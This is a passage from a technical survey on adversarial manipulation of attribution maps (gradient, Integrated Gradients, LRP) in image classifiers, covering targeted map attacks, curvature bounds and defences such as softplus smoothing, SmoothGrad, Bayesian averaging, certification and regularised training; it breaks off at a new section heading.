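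The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced the overlap far more, and the mass-centre attack produced the most visible changes. For a photograph of a trailer truck, the region attack moved the map's focus from the truck to a cloud above it, although the network still classified the image as a trailer truck.

Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, but it is still vulnerable. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, from November 2026, tries to fix the drastic changes that imperceptible input changes cause in Integrated Gradients maps. In a smaller test on 100 images, Ghorbani and colleagues successfully attacked deep Taylor decomposition, the framework behind the z⁺-rule.

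They do not conclude that the attribution methods are broken. A gradient map correctly gives the network's slopes at both the original and the altered image, and those slopes differ. This defence describes the gradient accurately, but it does not help a clinician who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy.

### Forcing a chosen map

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made the map of one image look like the map of another. They started with two random photographs, computed the target map eᵗ from one, and altered the other, x, to minimise

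‖e(x′) − eᵗ‖² + c · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

Here x′ is the altered image and f stands for the outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs where they were. Clipping x′ after each step of gradient descent ensured that it remained a valid image.

They multiplied the map term by 10¹¹ and the output term by 10⁶. The map term needs such a large weight because even very different normalised maps have a tiny squared difference.

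Gradient descent on this loss needs the derivative of the map. For a gradient map, that is the second derivative of the score, which is zero in a ReLU network everywhere except at the kinks, where it does not exist. The optimiser therefore has no direction to follow, even when a kink that would change the map is very close.

Dombrowski and colleagues solved this by replacing each ReLU during the attack with a softplus:

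softplus(z) = (1/βₛ) · log(1 + exp(βₛz))

The slope of a softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, going from 0.05 to 0.95 over a range of about 6/βₛ around zero. With βₛ = 10, a neuron's sum can be 0.3 away from zero and still influence the optimiser. With βₛ = 100, the softplus network is much closer to the original, but the range is ten times narrower. The attack therefore raised βₛ from 10 to 100 as it ran, which gave slightly better results than a fixed value. The finished image was then tested on the original ReLU network.

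The main experiment used VGG-16 and 100 images for each of six methods:

- the gradient map
- gradient×input
- Integrated Gradients
- guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero when it passes back through a ReLU
- pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data before computing a gradient
- LRP with the zᴮ-rule in the first layer and the z⁺-rule everywhere else

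For all six methods, the manipulated map closely resembled the target, as measured by structural similarity, Pearson correlation and mean squared error. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. The altered photographs looked very similar to the originals. No image changed class, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001.

The attack on gradient maps worked about equally well on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. The additional test on LRP used only one architecture, a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, and the paper shows two examples of successful attacks.

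### LRP under the same attack

LRP had no clear advantage over the gradient. The attacks ran for 1,500 steps on each method, and both methods' maps ended close to the target. The results do not support a precise ranking, because Dombrowski and colleagues chose the step size separately for each method, and the step size for LRP was a fifth of that for the gradient.

The attack on LRP is simpler in one respect: it omits the gradual increase in βₛ, which did not speed it up. The paper's explanation is that the LRP rules do not explicitly depend on the second derivative of ReLU. The z⁺-rule divides relevance using activations and weights, and the derivative of an activation involves only the first derivative of ReLU, which is not zero for active neurons.

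The two-layer network from the earlier sections shows what this means. At the input (1, 2), its score is −x₁ + 3x₂ = 5 and its gradient map is (−1, 3). Small changes to the input do not alter the gradient map at all. Dombrowski and colleagues start LRP with a relevance of 1 instead of the score, so the z⁺ map consists of the shares

(x₁/(x₁ + x₂), x₂/(x₁ + x₂))

which are (1/3, 2/3) at this input. Increasing x₁ raises the first share at a rate of 2/9, and increasing x₂ lowers it at a rate of 1/9. An attacker can read off immediately which way to move.

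The attacker can also keep the score constant. Moving in a straight line from (1, 2) to (4, 3) leaves the score at 5 and the gradient map at (−1, 3), while the z⁺ map changes from (0.33, 0.67) to (0.57, 0.43). This is a large change to the input, and in two dimensions the attacker has only one line to follow, whereas an image has many more dimensions and so gives the attacker far more directions to choose from.

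### Why small changes add up

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the role of dimension with a single neuron, f(x) = g(w·x), where g is a smooth activation function. Its gradient map is g′(w·x) · w. To a first approximation, a small change δ alters every score by the proportion

(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If each δᵢ has size r and the same sign as its weight, all the terms in w·δ are positive and their sum is r · Σ|wᵢ|. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the sum typically has size r · √(Σwᵢ²). For a colour image with 150,528 values and normally distributed weights, the coordinated change has about 310 times the effect of the random one, although both change each value by the same amount.

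This also fits their finding that ImageNet photographs were easier to attack than the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, although the two experiments used different networks.

All the scores of a single neuron change by the same proportion, so the pattern of the map stays the same. The pattern changes only when several neurons with different weights respond differently. In deeper networks, an attack on the map need not disturb the prediction, although in a single neuron the same δ has the greatest effect on both. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the change that most damages the map and the one that most damages the prediction on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and concluded that the two can be perpendicular.

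Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the map, but it offers little protection in so many dimensions because the map can still move a long way in small steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 in all 150,528 values is hard to see, yet its Euclidean length is about 12.

Maps whose scores sum to one, by contrast, are never far apart. If one map spreads its relevance evenly over 5,000 pixels and another over 5,000 different pixels, they are only 0.02 apart. To guarantee that no invisible change turns one into the other, the map's Lipschitz constant would have to be below 0.02/12, or about 0.0017. A continuous map can have a much larger constant.

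The attacker also has more values to adjust than conditions to meet. The attacker must match about 50,000 pixel scores in the target map and hold an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 outputs constant, but can adjust about 150,000 input values. If the map and the outputs are treated as locally linear, about 99,000 degrees of freedom remain. The size of the necessary change depends on how strongly the map responds to the input, so this count alone does not show that the change is small. In the experiments on VGG-16, a small change was enough for the z⁺-rule.

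### The curvature of constant output

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the gradient's vulnerability geometrically. All inputs that give one class the same score form a surface in input space, like a contour line on a map. An attacker who keeps the score constant moves along this surface. The gradient is always perpendicular to the surface, so its direction can change only if the surface bends.

Curvature measures how fast a curve or surface bends. Moving a distance of 0.1 along a circle turns the perpendicular by about half a degree if the radius is 10, and by 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1. A surface in many dimensions bends by different amounts in different directions. Its principal curvatures describe this bending, and λ denotes the largest of them in absolute value.

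The theorem concerns the gradient map scaled to length 1, n(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, in a network with softplus activations. It assumes that the gradient's length stays above some positive number m near the input, and that the nearby part of the surface is connected. For two inputs p and q on that part, it states that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ βₛ · C · d(p, q)

where d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path along the surface and C depends on the weights and on m.

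The proof has three main steps:

1. The slope of a softplus is at most 1, and its second derivative is at most βₛ/4. The second derivatives of the whole network are therefore limited by βₛ times a constant built from the sizes of the weight matrices.
2. Along the surface, curvature is the second derivative divided by the length of the gradient. Since that length is at least m, the largest curvature is at most βₛ · C.
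3. Adding up the turns along the shortest path from p to q gives the limit on the total change.

As βₛ grows, the softplus approaches a ReLU and the bound goes to infinity. This matches the geometry of a ReLU network, whose surfaces are flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. Two nearly identical images may also be far apart along the surface, because the path along it can be much longer than the straight line between them.

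The bound shows the direction of βₛ's effect but gives little information about its size. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the bound is informative only when the right-hand side is below 2. C contains products of the sizes of all the weight matrices, which can be very large in a network as deep as VGG-16. A large bound also does not prove that an attack exists.

The theorem covers only the gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues left propagation methods such as LRP to future work, although their experiments led them to expect similar results. A proof for LRP would have to account for more than the curvature of the surface. In the two-layer example, the score is constant along the straight line from (1, 2) to (4, 3), but the z⁺ map still changes. The gradient×input map also changes, from (−1, 6) to (−4, 9), because it multiplies the gradient by the input.

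The link to curvature suggests several defences, such as smoothing the network or averaging maps over noise. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead penalises large second derivatives during training, and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses noise to guarantee that a certified map stays the same under any input change below a certain size.

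### Attacks without access to the network

The attacks described so far require the network's weights. Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) showed in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker does not need them if a service returns both the prediction and the map for any image submitted.

Their algorithm, AttaXAI, makes many copies of the current image, adds random noise to each, and submits them. It scores the copies with a loss like that of Dombrowski and colleagues and moves the image towards the noise that gave better scores. Because it compares whole maps at separate points, it doesn't need the map's derivative, so it works even though the second derivative of ReLU vanishes.

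Tamam and colleagues attacked five attribution methods, including LRP, on 100 image pairs for each combination of dataset and network, using up to 50,000 queries per attack. The attacks left the predicted classes unchanged and often stalled after about 25,000 queries.

On VGG-16 with ImageNet, the mean squared error between the manipulated map and the target fell to about 10⁻¹⁰ for every method except guided backpropagation, where it was about ten times as large. If the maps summed to one, as in the work of Dombrowski and colleagues, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ means a typical pixel was off by half the average score, so the heatmap would resemble the target but not match it exactly.

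The gradient map was the easiest to manipulate overall. On Inception-v3, LRP did better than the gradient but about the same as gradient×input and DeepLIFT. The paper's general formula for LRP complicates this comparison because it does not specify how the rule treats negative weights, and a rule close to LRP-0 would behave like gradient×input. Mean squared error also complicates it because the measure depends on how concentrated the maps are. A method that puts its scores on a few pixels gets a larger error for the same kind of mismatch, so it may look harder to attack than it is.

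*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) reduced the attack to a single step. Given a photograph of a dog for which the network ranks "cat" as the second most likely class, the attacker picks a cat image that the network classifies with high confidence. The attacker computes the cat image's attribution map, takes the highest-scoring pixels, and blends their values into the dog photograph with a weight between 3% and 15%. The attacker needs only predictions and attribution maps, but cannot choose what the new map will look like.

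On ResNet-18 and the image transformer ViT-B/16, these input changes altered gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and a variant of DeepLIFT more than Gaussian noise did, and they worked better on the transformer. Pesce and colleagues did not test LRP. They measured the total absolute change in the scores relative to the original map, so part of the effect could be a change in overall scale, which a normalised heatmap would not show. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends explanation attacks to models that process images and text together.

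### How much the network matters

How easy an attribution method is to attack can depend on the network. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) measured this for gradient maps on networks they trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They scaled each map to length 1 and searched for the input change that altered it most, with a penalty for altering the prediction.

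The average score was 0.61 for ResNet-50, which corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees between the original map and the attacked one. For a version of ViT-B/16 with ReLU activations, it was 0.11, or about 6 degrees. Pesce and colleagues instead found the transformer easier to attack, but their networks, training data and measures were different. Training ResNet-50 with a larger learning rate reduced its score from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised its accuracy from 77% to 83%. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to the fact that large learning rates tend to produce networks with less curvature.

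The attack in this study may have missed some weaknesses of the ReLU networks. Instead of switching to softplus, Mehrpanah and colleagues explained the logarithm of the class probability, whose second derivative is not zero even with ReLU. Its gradient is

∇ log pₖ = ∇zₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ

where the z are logits and the p are probabilities. As long as no neuron switches, the logit gradients are constant, and this expression can change only if the probabilities change. The optimiser therefore gets its guidance from changes in the probabilities, which the penalty discourages, and gets none about nearby kinks. It may still cross kinks by chance. The study also covers gradient×input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, but not LRP.

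### A direct comparison with the z⁺-rule

In *Respect the model*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2024) repeated the targeted manipulation on 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and included the z⁺-rule. Their method, Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), resembles LRP but treats all neurons at one image position as a single vector. A position in the layer below receives a larger share if its contribution points in the same direction as that vector.

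The attack changed the input by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. A higher similarity between the manipulated map and the original means a more robust method. SRD scored highest on both structural similarity and Pearson correlation. In an example with a goldfish, SRD's map still highlighted the fish after the attack, but the other maps, including LRP's, no longer did.

Two choices in the experiment may have helped SRD. Han and colleagues used a constant in place of the weights that link SRD's map to a particular class, so the map under attack did not depend on the class score. They also used the same step size for every method, five times the size that Dombrowski and colleagues used for LRP. A badly chosen step size can make an attack fail and the attribution method look robust.

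*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) presents the same attack as part of a larger framework. Both papers also report identical results for random noise on 752 other images, so they count as one body of evidence. In the table, stability is a form of maximum sensitivity, so lower values are better. Fidelity is a correlation between the map's scores and the network's output, so higher values are better.

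| Method | Stability, VGG-16 | Stability, ResNet-50 | Fidelity, VGG-16 | Fidelity, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.093 | 0.063 |
| Gradient×input | 0.181 | 0.178 | −0.013 | −0.018 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.171 | −0.017 | −0.016 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.190 | 0.166 | −0.005 | −0.002 |
| LRP, z⁺-rule | 0.182 | 0.105 | 0.098 | 0.012 |
| SRD, full resolution | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.069 | 0.082 |

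The z⁺-rule was no more stable than the gradient on VGG-16, the network used in most of the attacks on LRP, even under random noise. On ResNet-50, maps from the z⁺-rule changed about 40% less than gradient maps but had fidelity close to zero, so their stability is a poor reason to prefer the rule there. Han and colleagues suggest that many attribution methods handle residual connections badly, which could explain the low fidelity.

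## Smoothing the network or averaging over noise

An attack on a gradient map works by pushing neurons past their kinks, where the network's slope changes abruptly. Rounding off the kinks makes these changes gradual. Dombrowski and colleagues leave the network that makes the predictions unchanged, replace every ReLU in a copy with a softplus, and compute the attribution map on the copy. Their attack also used softplus functions, but with a sharpness βₛ of 10 to 100, which kept the copy close to the original. For the defence, they recommend a βₛ of about 1.

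### What a smaller βₛ does to the map

In the two-layer network f = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), the second hidden neuron switches off between the inputs (0.67, 2) and (0.66, 2). The table shows the gradient map at both inputs and at (1, 2), which is further from the kink at 3x₁ = x₂.

| Activation function | At (1, 2) | At (0.67, 2) | At (0.66, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) | (2, 2) |
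| Softplus, βₛ = 100 | (−1, 3) | (−0.19, 2.73) | (1.64, 2.12) |
| Softplus, βₛ = 10 | (−1, 3) | (0.43, 2.52) | (0.65, 2.45) |
| Softplus, βₛ = 1 | (−0.29, 2.64) | (0.36, 2.37) | (0.38, 2.36) |
| Softplus, βₛ = 0.1 | (−0.43, 1.67) | (−0.37, 1.63) | (−0.37, 1.63) |

The map moves by a distance of 3.16 between the last two inputs with ReLU, but by only 0.02 with βₛ = 1. However, βₛ = 1 also changes the map at (1, 2), where no neuron is about to switch. If βₛ falls further, all three maps approach (−0.5, 1.5), because the slope of each softplus tends to ½ for every input. In deeper networks the slopes tend to other constants, which depend on the weights but not on the input. Extreme smoothing therefore gives every input the same map, which is perfectly stable but useless for explaining individual predictions.

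LRP applies its usual rules using the copy's activations. A neuron whose sum is 0 has an activation of 0 under ReLU but 0.69 under a softplus with βₛ = 1, so it receives relevance in the copy. Suppose two neurons with sums of 3 and 0 feed into the same neuron above, with equal positive weights. Under the z⁺-rule, they receive 100% and 0% of its relevance in the original network, and 81% and 19% in the copy. The z⁺-rule also avoids the huge fractions that Ancona and colleagues suspected were degrading LRP-0 maps on softplus networks.

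Gradient maps also look more like LRP maps as βₛ falls, plausibly because a neuron's influence fades in both cases as it approaches its kink. At the kink, however, the neuron's share is zero under the z⁺-rule, while the slope of a softplus is still ½.

As Dombrowski and colleagues lowered βₛ, the maps of manipulated images became less like the attacker's target and more like the original map. This happened for all six methods they had attacked, including LRP with the z⁺-rule and the zᴮ-rule. For the gradient, this is probably because the attack moves many sums only slightly past zero. With βₛ = 1, the slope of a softplus hardly changes over such a small shift.

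### The link to SmoothGrad

Averaging maps over noisy copies of the image also brought back the original map, provided the noise was strong enough. For a single ReLU neuron, the two kinds of smoothing are mathematically the same. The slope of a ReLU is 1 if the neuron's sum z is positive and 0 otherwise. If noise shifts the sum by a random amount u, the average slope is the probability that z + u is positive. When u follows a logistic distribution with a suitable spread, this probability is

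P(z + u > 0) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βₛz))

which is exactly the slope of a softplus. The logistic distribution closely resembles a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.7/βₛ, so the Gaussian noise of SmoothGrad has almost the same effect.

The equivalence between SmoothGrad and softplus smoothing does not hold for whole networks. Input noise shifts a neuron's weighted sum in proportion to the length of its weight vector, so SmoothGrad smooths neurons with large weights more, while softplus smoothing uses the same βₛ for every neuron. In deeper layers, the noise also shifts the sums of many neurons together. For deep networks, Dombrowski and colleagues report only that the two methods give visually similar maps.

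Softplus smoothing takes much less computation than SmoothGrad because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50.

### Attacks on the smoothed map

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can optimise against the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 such attacks for the gradient and for LRP, once with softplus smoothing at βₛ = 0.8 and once with averaging over noise. By all three similarity measures, the manipulated maps were mostly further from the target than without smoothing, even though the changes to the images were about as large or larger. The two kinds of smoothing protected the maps about equally well. Softplus smoothing also helped the other four methods.

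However, the attacks on the softplus maps were mostly shorter. The attack ran for 1,500 steps on the unsmoothed maps for five of the six methods, and for 500 steps or fewer on the softplus maps for five of the six. A smoother map may need fewer steps, but a longer attack might have come closer to the target.

### Which network the map explains

A map computed on the smoothed copy explains that copy, whose output can differ from the original network's. At the input (1, 2), the copy with βₛ = 1 has a score of 4.78 instead of 5. A single softplus exceeds a ReLU by at most 0.69/βₛ, but later layers can amplify these differences. For DenseNet-121, Dombrowski and colleagues had to raise βₛ to between 30 and 300 during the attack, which smooths the network far less than a defence with βₛ = 1, because maps from smoother copies did not resemble those of the ReLU network.

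Explaining the copy can still be useful. The single-neuron result suggests that the copy's slopes approximate the original network's average slopes around the image, and someone who wants to know which features the network uses consistently may prefer that average. But an auditor examining one particular decision needs evidence that the copy reaches it in the same way. Two quick checks are whether the copy predicts the same class and whether removing the pixels that score highest in the copy's map lowers the original network's score.

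The right βₛ also depends on the scale of the network's activations. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* gives the identity

softplus(z; βₛ = 1) = 10 · softplus(z/10; βₛ = 10)

Setting βₛ = 1 therefore hardly smooths a network whose sums are in the hundreds. The ε-rule has the same weakness, because ε is also an absolute amount.

### SmoothLRP

Raulf, Däubener and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothLRP*, applied the idea of SmoothGrad to relevance. SmoothLRP averages the LRP maps of n noisy copies of the input:

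SmoothLRP(x) = (1/n) Σₖ R(x + ηₖ), with ηₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Raulf and colleagues used 50 noisy copies with σ = 0.05 and the image classifier VGG-16. On a photograph of a castle, they compared smoothed and ordinary maps for LRP-0, the ε-rule, the γ-rule and a composite of several rules. The smoothed maps had less noise below the castle and more connected areas of positive relevance around it, though the researchers call these improvements minor. For LRP-0 on a ReLU network, the smoothed map is close to SmoothGrad multiplied by the input, as long as the noise is small compared with the pixel values.

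With the composite, smoothing reduced background noise in almost all of the first 300 ImageNet validation images. In some, it moved the map's focus to a different part of the picture. Six people who compared the smoothed and ordinary maps tended to prefer the ordinary map when it showed many edges and details, which averaging often blurs.

Raulf and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not measure their stability. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked LRP averaged over noise, which amounts to attacking SmoothLRP, and their results provide evidence that averaging protects relevance maps. Binder and colleagues measured stability under random changes and found that averaged LRP maps can vary more or less than averaged gradient maps, depending on the LRP rule.

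The spread of the 50 maps may also help to detect attacks on the prediction. Raulf and colleagues altered 300 photographs with a standard attack designed to make a network misclassify them, and it succeeded on 253. Relevance varied more between noisy copies of altered images than between noisy copies of clean ones. A threshold on this variation, chosen using 20 other photographs, flagged 138 of the 253. They then turned the 1,000 pixels with the most variable relevance white, and repeated this until the predicted class changed. This restored the correct class for 44 images, or 17% of the successful attacks. They do not report how many clean photographs the threshold would wrongly flag. The experiment also used the ε-rule with ε = 10⁻⁹, which on a ReLU network is practically gradient×input, so it does not test the rules that distinguish LRP from gradients.

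### Averaging over a Bayesian network

One can also vary the weights instead of adding noise to the input. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights rather than one fixed set. To make a prediction, one draws several sets of weights, runs the network with each and averages the outputs. One can likewise compute an LRP map for each set and average the maps.

Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2022), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether such maps are more stable. They measured the share of the top k% of pixels, ranked by absolute relevance, that was the same before and after an attack. They used 500 test images each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The tests covered the ε-rule with ε = 0.1, the γ-rule with γ = 0.1 and the z⁺-rule, with up to 100 sets of weights per image.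 For comparison, they trained ordinary networks of the same design.

An attack on one MNIST digit failed to change either network's predicted class. The ordinary network's map kept 46% of its top pixels, and the Bayesian network's map kept 68%. The top pixels made up 30% of the image, so two unrelated maps would share about 30% of them. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Bayesian maps were more stable under all three rules, including when attacks targeted the map. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was modest.

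When attacks target the prediction, the maps may stay stable only because the predictions do. Carbone and colleagues checked this by comparing changes in the maps with changes in the predictions. In ordinary networks, the maps changed substantially even when the predictions hardly moved. In Bayesian networks, the maps tended to change most for the images whose predictions changed most, as one would want from a faithful map.

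The attacks on the map itself were weak, so they show little about the worst case. They ran for 10 steps, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues used 300 and Dombrowski and colleagues used up to 4,000.

Carbone and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the stability. Realistic images occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible inputs. Training data determine how the network's output changes along this surface, but not its slope perpendicular to the surface. For any set of weights, another set gives the same outputs on the surface but has the opposite perpendicular slope. If both sets are equally probable, the perpendicular slopes cancel in the average, and only the slopes along the surface remain.

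The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and unlimited training data, and Carbone and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 is too far from these conditions. The proof is also about gradients and includes LRP only through an approximation that multiplies a gradient by the difference between the image and a reference image, so it does not cover the z⁺-rule or the γ-rule as the experiments applied them. Training accurate Bayesian networks on large datasets takes so much computation that the study did not attempt ImageNet.

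### What a certificate guarantees

When one attack fails, a better one might still succeed, but a certificate covers every input change up to a given size. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* obtains certificates for individual pixels from noisy copies of the image.

The basic technique turns each map into yes-or-no labels, for example by labelling a pixel as important if its score is among the top fifth. It then computes the labels for many noisy copies and takes a majority vote for each pixel. Suppose a pixel gets the winning label with probability p, which must be above ½, under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The vote for that pixel then stays the same for every input change with a Euclidean length below

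R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Since one can only estimate p from a sample, the guarantee itself holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. Pixels with p too close to ½ receive no certificate.

The argument uses only the finished maps, so it applies to LRP as well as to gradients, but the guaranteed distance is usually small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, it is 0.32. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 is barely visible, yet that change has a length of about 12. Even with p = 0.999, extending the guarantee to a change of that size would require noise with a standard deviation of about 4, which would completely hide the image.

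The certificate applies only to the label that the vote assigns to a pixel, not to the exact scores or the prediction. It also does not measure faithfulness, since a method that labels the same pixels as important in every image would have certificates of unlimited size.

### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reduces the influence of erratic gradients without adding noise. At each small step from the baseline to the image, the score changes by some amount δf, which Integrated Gradients in effect divides among the features roughly in proportion to their derivatives gᵢ. The new method instead gives feature i the share

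wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

and adds up wᵢ · δf over all steps. The shares sum to one, so the scores still add up to the difference between the two outputs. The parameter τ, called the temperature, controls how evenly the method divides each step. A small τ gives nearly everything to the feature with the largest derivative, and a large τ gives every feature almost the same share.

When the input changes by a small amount η, the map changes partly because the score along the path changes and partly because the shares do. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, the total change is at most

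(L₁ + ½L₂D) · ‖η‖ + L₁²L₂D · ‖η‖ / (2τ)

Here L₁ is the steepest slope of the score, L₂ limits how fast the gradient can change, and D is the distance from the baseline to the image. Only the second term, which comes from the shares, depends on τ, and doubling τ halves it.

As τ grows without limit, the map becomes uniform, and each of the N features receives the score (f(x) − f(x′))/N. The paper recommends τ = 3 because much higher values make the attributions less faithful and less well placed on the object. But even at τ = 3, a feature with a derivative of 0.1 gets a share only 0.3% larger than one with a derivative of zero. If most derivatives are this small, the map is nearly uniform.

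The adversarial test used 100 steps of optimisation from each of three random starting points and kept the predicted class fixed. For ReLU networks, it replaced ReLU with softplus during the attack and measured the result on the original network. The table shows the relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the image, so lower values mean more stable maps.

| Network | Integrated Gradients | Entropy-regularised version |
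|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 117.3 | 1.0 |
| EfficientNet | 65.0 | 14.2 |
| MobileNetV4 | 40.6 | 11.1 |
| ViT-Base | 52.3 | 4.4 |
| EVA-02 | 65.5 | 4.1 |
| DeiT3 | 77.7 | 1.9 |

The new method does better on all six networks, by a factor of 4 to 114. A nearly constant background would produce much of this advantage by itself, because the measure divides the change in the map by the map's total size, and the background adds to the size but not to the change. The attack also tried to increase the angle between the two maps, and that angle stays small if both consist mostly of the same constant.

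Adding a large constant to every score in a map shrinks the map's relative change towards zero without changing the order of the scores. Removal tests depend only on that order, so they do not expose the problem. Pearson correlation ignores the constant, so it would be a better test of whether the visible pattern is stable.

Squaring the derivatives also discards their signs, so at any given step, a feature that raises the score and one that lowers it get the same share if their derivatives are equally large. The comparisons include gradient-based methods but not LRP.

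### Training for stable maps

All the methods above except the Bayesian one leave the trained network as it is. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* instead changes the training, with the advantage that the map explains the same network that makes the predictions.

The paper's starting point is a bound on the gradient map. Between two inputs, the map can change by at most

H · (length of the path between them)

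where H is the largest size of the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives. Unlike the curvature theorem, this bound allows the score to change along the way. The Hessian, in turn, has a bound that grows with the size of the weights and with βₛ, which suggests three changes to training:

- weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero
- softplus neurons in place of ReLU
- a penalty of ζ · ‖Hessian‖² in the training loss

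A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero or undefined, so the paper proves a separate bound that adds up the jumps in the gradient at the kinks along the path. This bound also shrinks with the weights, so weight decay helps here too.

Computing a full Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel. The penalty avoids this by drawing a random vector v with independent standard normal entries and using

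‖Hessian‖² = E ‖∇(v · ∇f)‖²

which takes only two backward passes. A single random vector per image gave an average error of about 6%.

The experiments used a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between the gradient map of a test image and that of a noisy copy. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range.

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation |
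|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU, weight decay | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| Softplus (βₛ = 10), weight decay | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| The same with ζ = 10⁻⁶ | 88.2% | 0.73 |
| The same with ζ = 10⁻⁴ | 86.5% | 0.88 |

Up to this point, the added stability comes with little loss of accuracy, and all the modified networks are more accurate than the plain one. With ζ = 10⁻², accuracy falls to 82.7% and the correlation rises only to 0.90. Very small values of βₛ also reduce accuracy. In theory, a network could undo the effect of a small βₛ by learning larger weights, but the trained networks did not do this.

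The paper also reports tests of LRP, with the zᴮ-rule in the first layer and the z⁺-rule elsewhere. The second column shows the plain ReLU network, and the third shows the network with ζ = 10⁻⁶.

| Method | Plain network | Modified network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient×input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

LRP on the plain network was more stable than any of the gradient methods on the modified one. Switching from the gradient to the z⁺-rule therefore improved stability under noise more than retraining did. Han and colleagues found no such advantage for the z⁺-rule on VGG-16, but they used a form of maximum sensitivity, which measures the largest change, whereas these correlations are averages over noise.

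The paper presents its methods as protection against manipulation, but these experiments use random noise. The plain network's correlation of 0.91 is therefore not evidence that LRP would resist an attack, and Dombrowski and colleagues had already manipulated LRP maps produced with the same two rules on VGG-16. The bounds also apply only to gradient maps.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a common way to protect predictions. At each training step, an optimiser looks for the small change to the image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) studied how adversarial training affects gradient maps and Integrated Gradients, but did not study LRP.

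The experiments used networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and evaluated the attribution maps on 1,000 test images per dataset that all versions of the network classified correctly. Under Gaussian noise, adversarial training made the maps more stable as measured by structural similarity. It also concentrated the scores on fewer pixels. But relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, got worse.

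To counter this, Bhusal and colleagues added a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block. The smoothing block blurs each channel of the activations with a Gaussian filter, mixes the channels with learned weights and adds the result to the original activations. The table shows relative output stability for gradient maps, where lower values are better.

| Dataset | Normal training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
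|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

The smoothing block recovers much of the loss in stability on two datasets and almost none on CIFAR-10, though the loss may not have been real. Adversarial training can raise the measure in two ways without making the map less stable. It makes the network's output steadier, which shrinks the measure's denominator, so the ratio can rise even when the map changes less. It also produces maps with more scores near zero, which raises the value because the measure divides by each pixel's own score.

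Adversarial training, with or without smoothing, reduces accuracy much more than weight decay or a mild Hessian penalty does. On Imagenette, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with smoothing added. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, both versions lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience. On a five-point scale, the students' agreement that the map made them trust the classification rose from 2.02 for the normal network to 3.14 for the smoothed one, which was less accurate but produced cleaner maps.

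## Model changes that alter the map and keep the predictions

Changing a network can change its attribution map for the same input. Rewriting the network to compute exactly the same function by different steps can alter LRP maps under many rules, but never gradient maps. A network can also be retrained to produce very different maps with almost the same predictions, and this works for both LRP and gradient maps.

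### Implementation invariance

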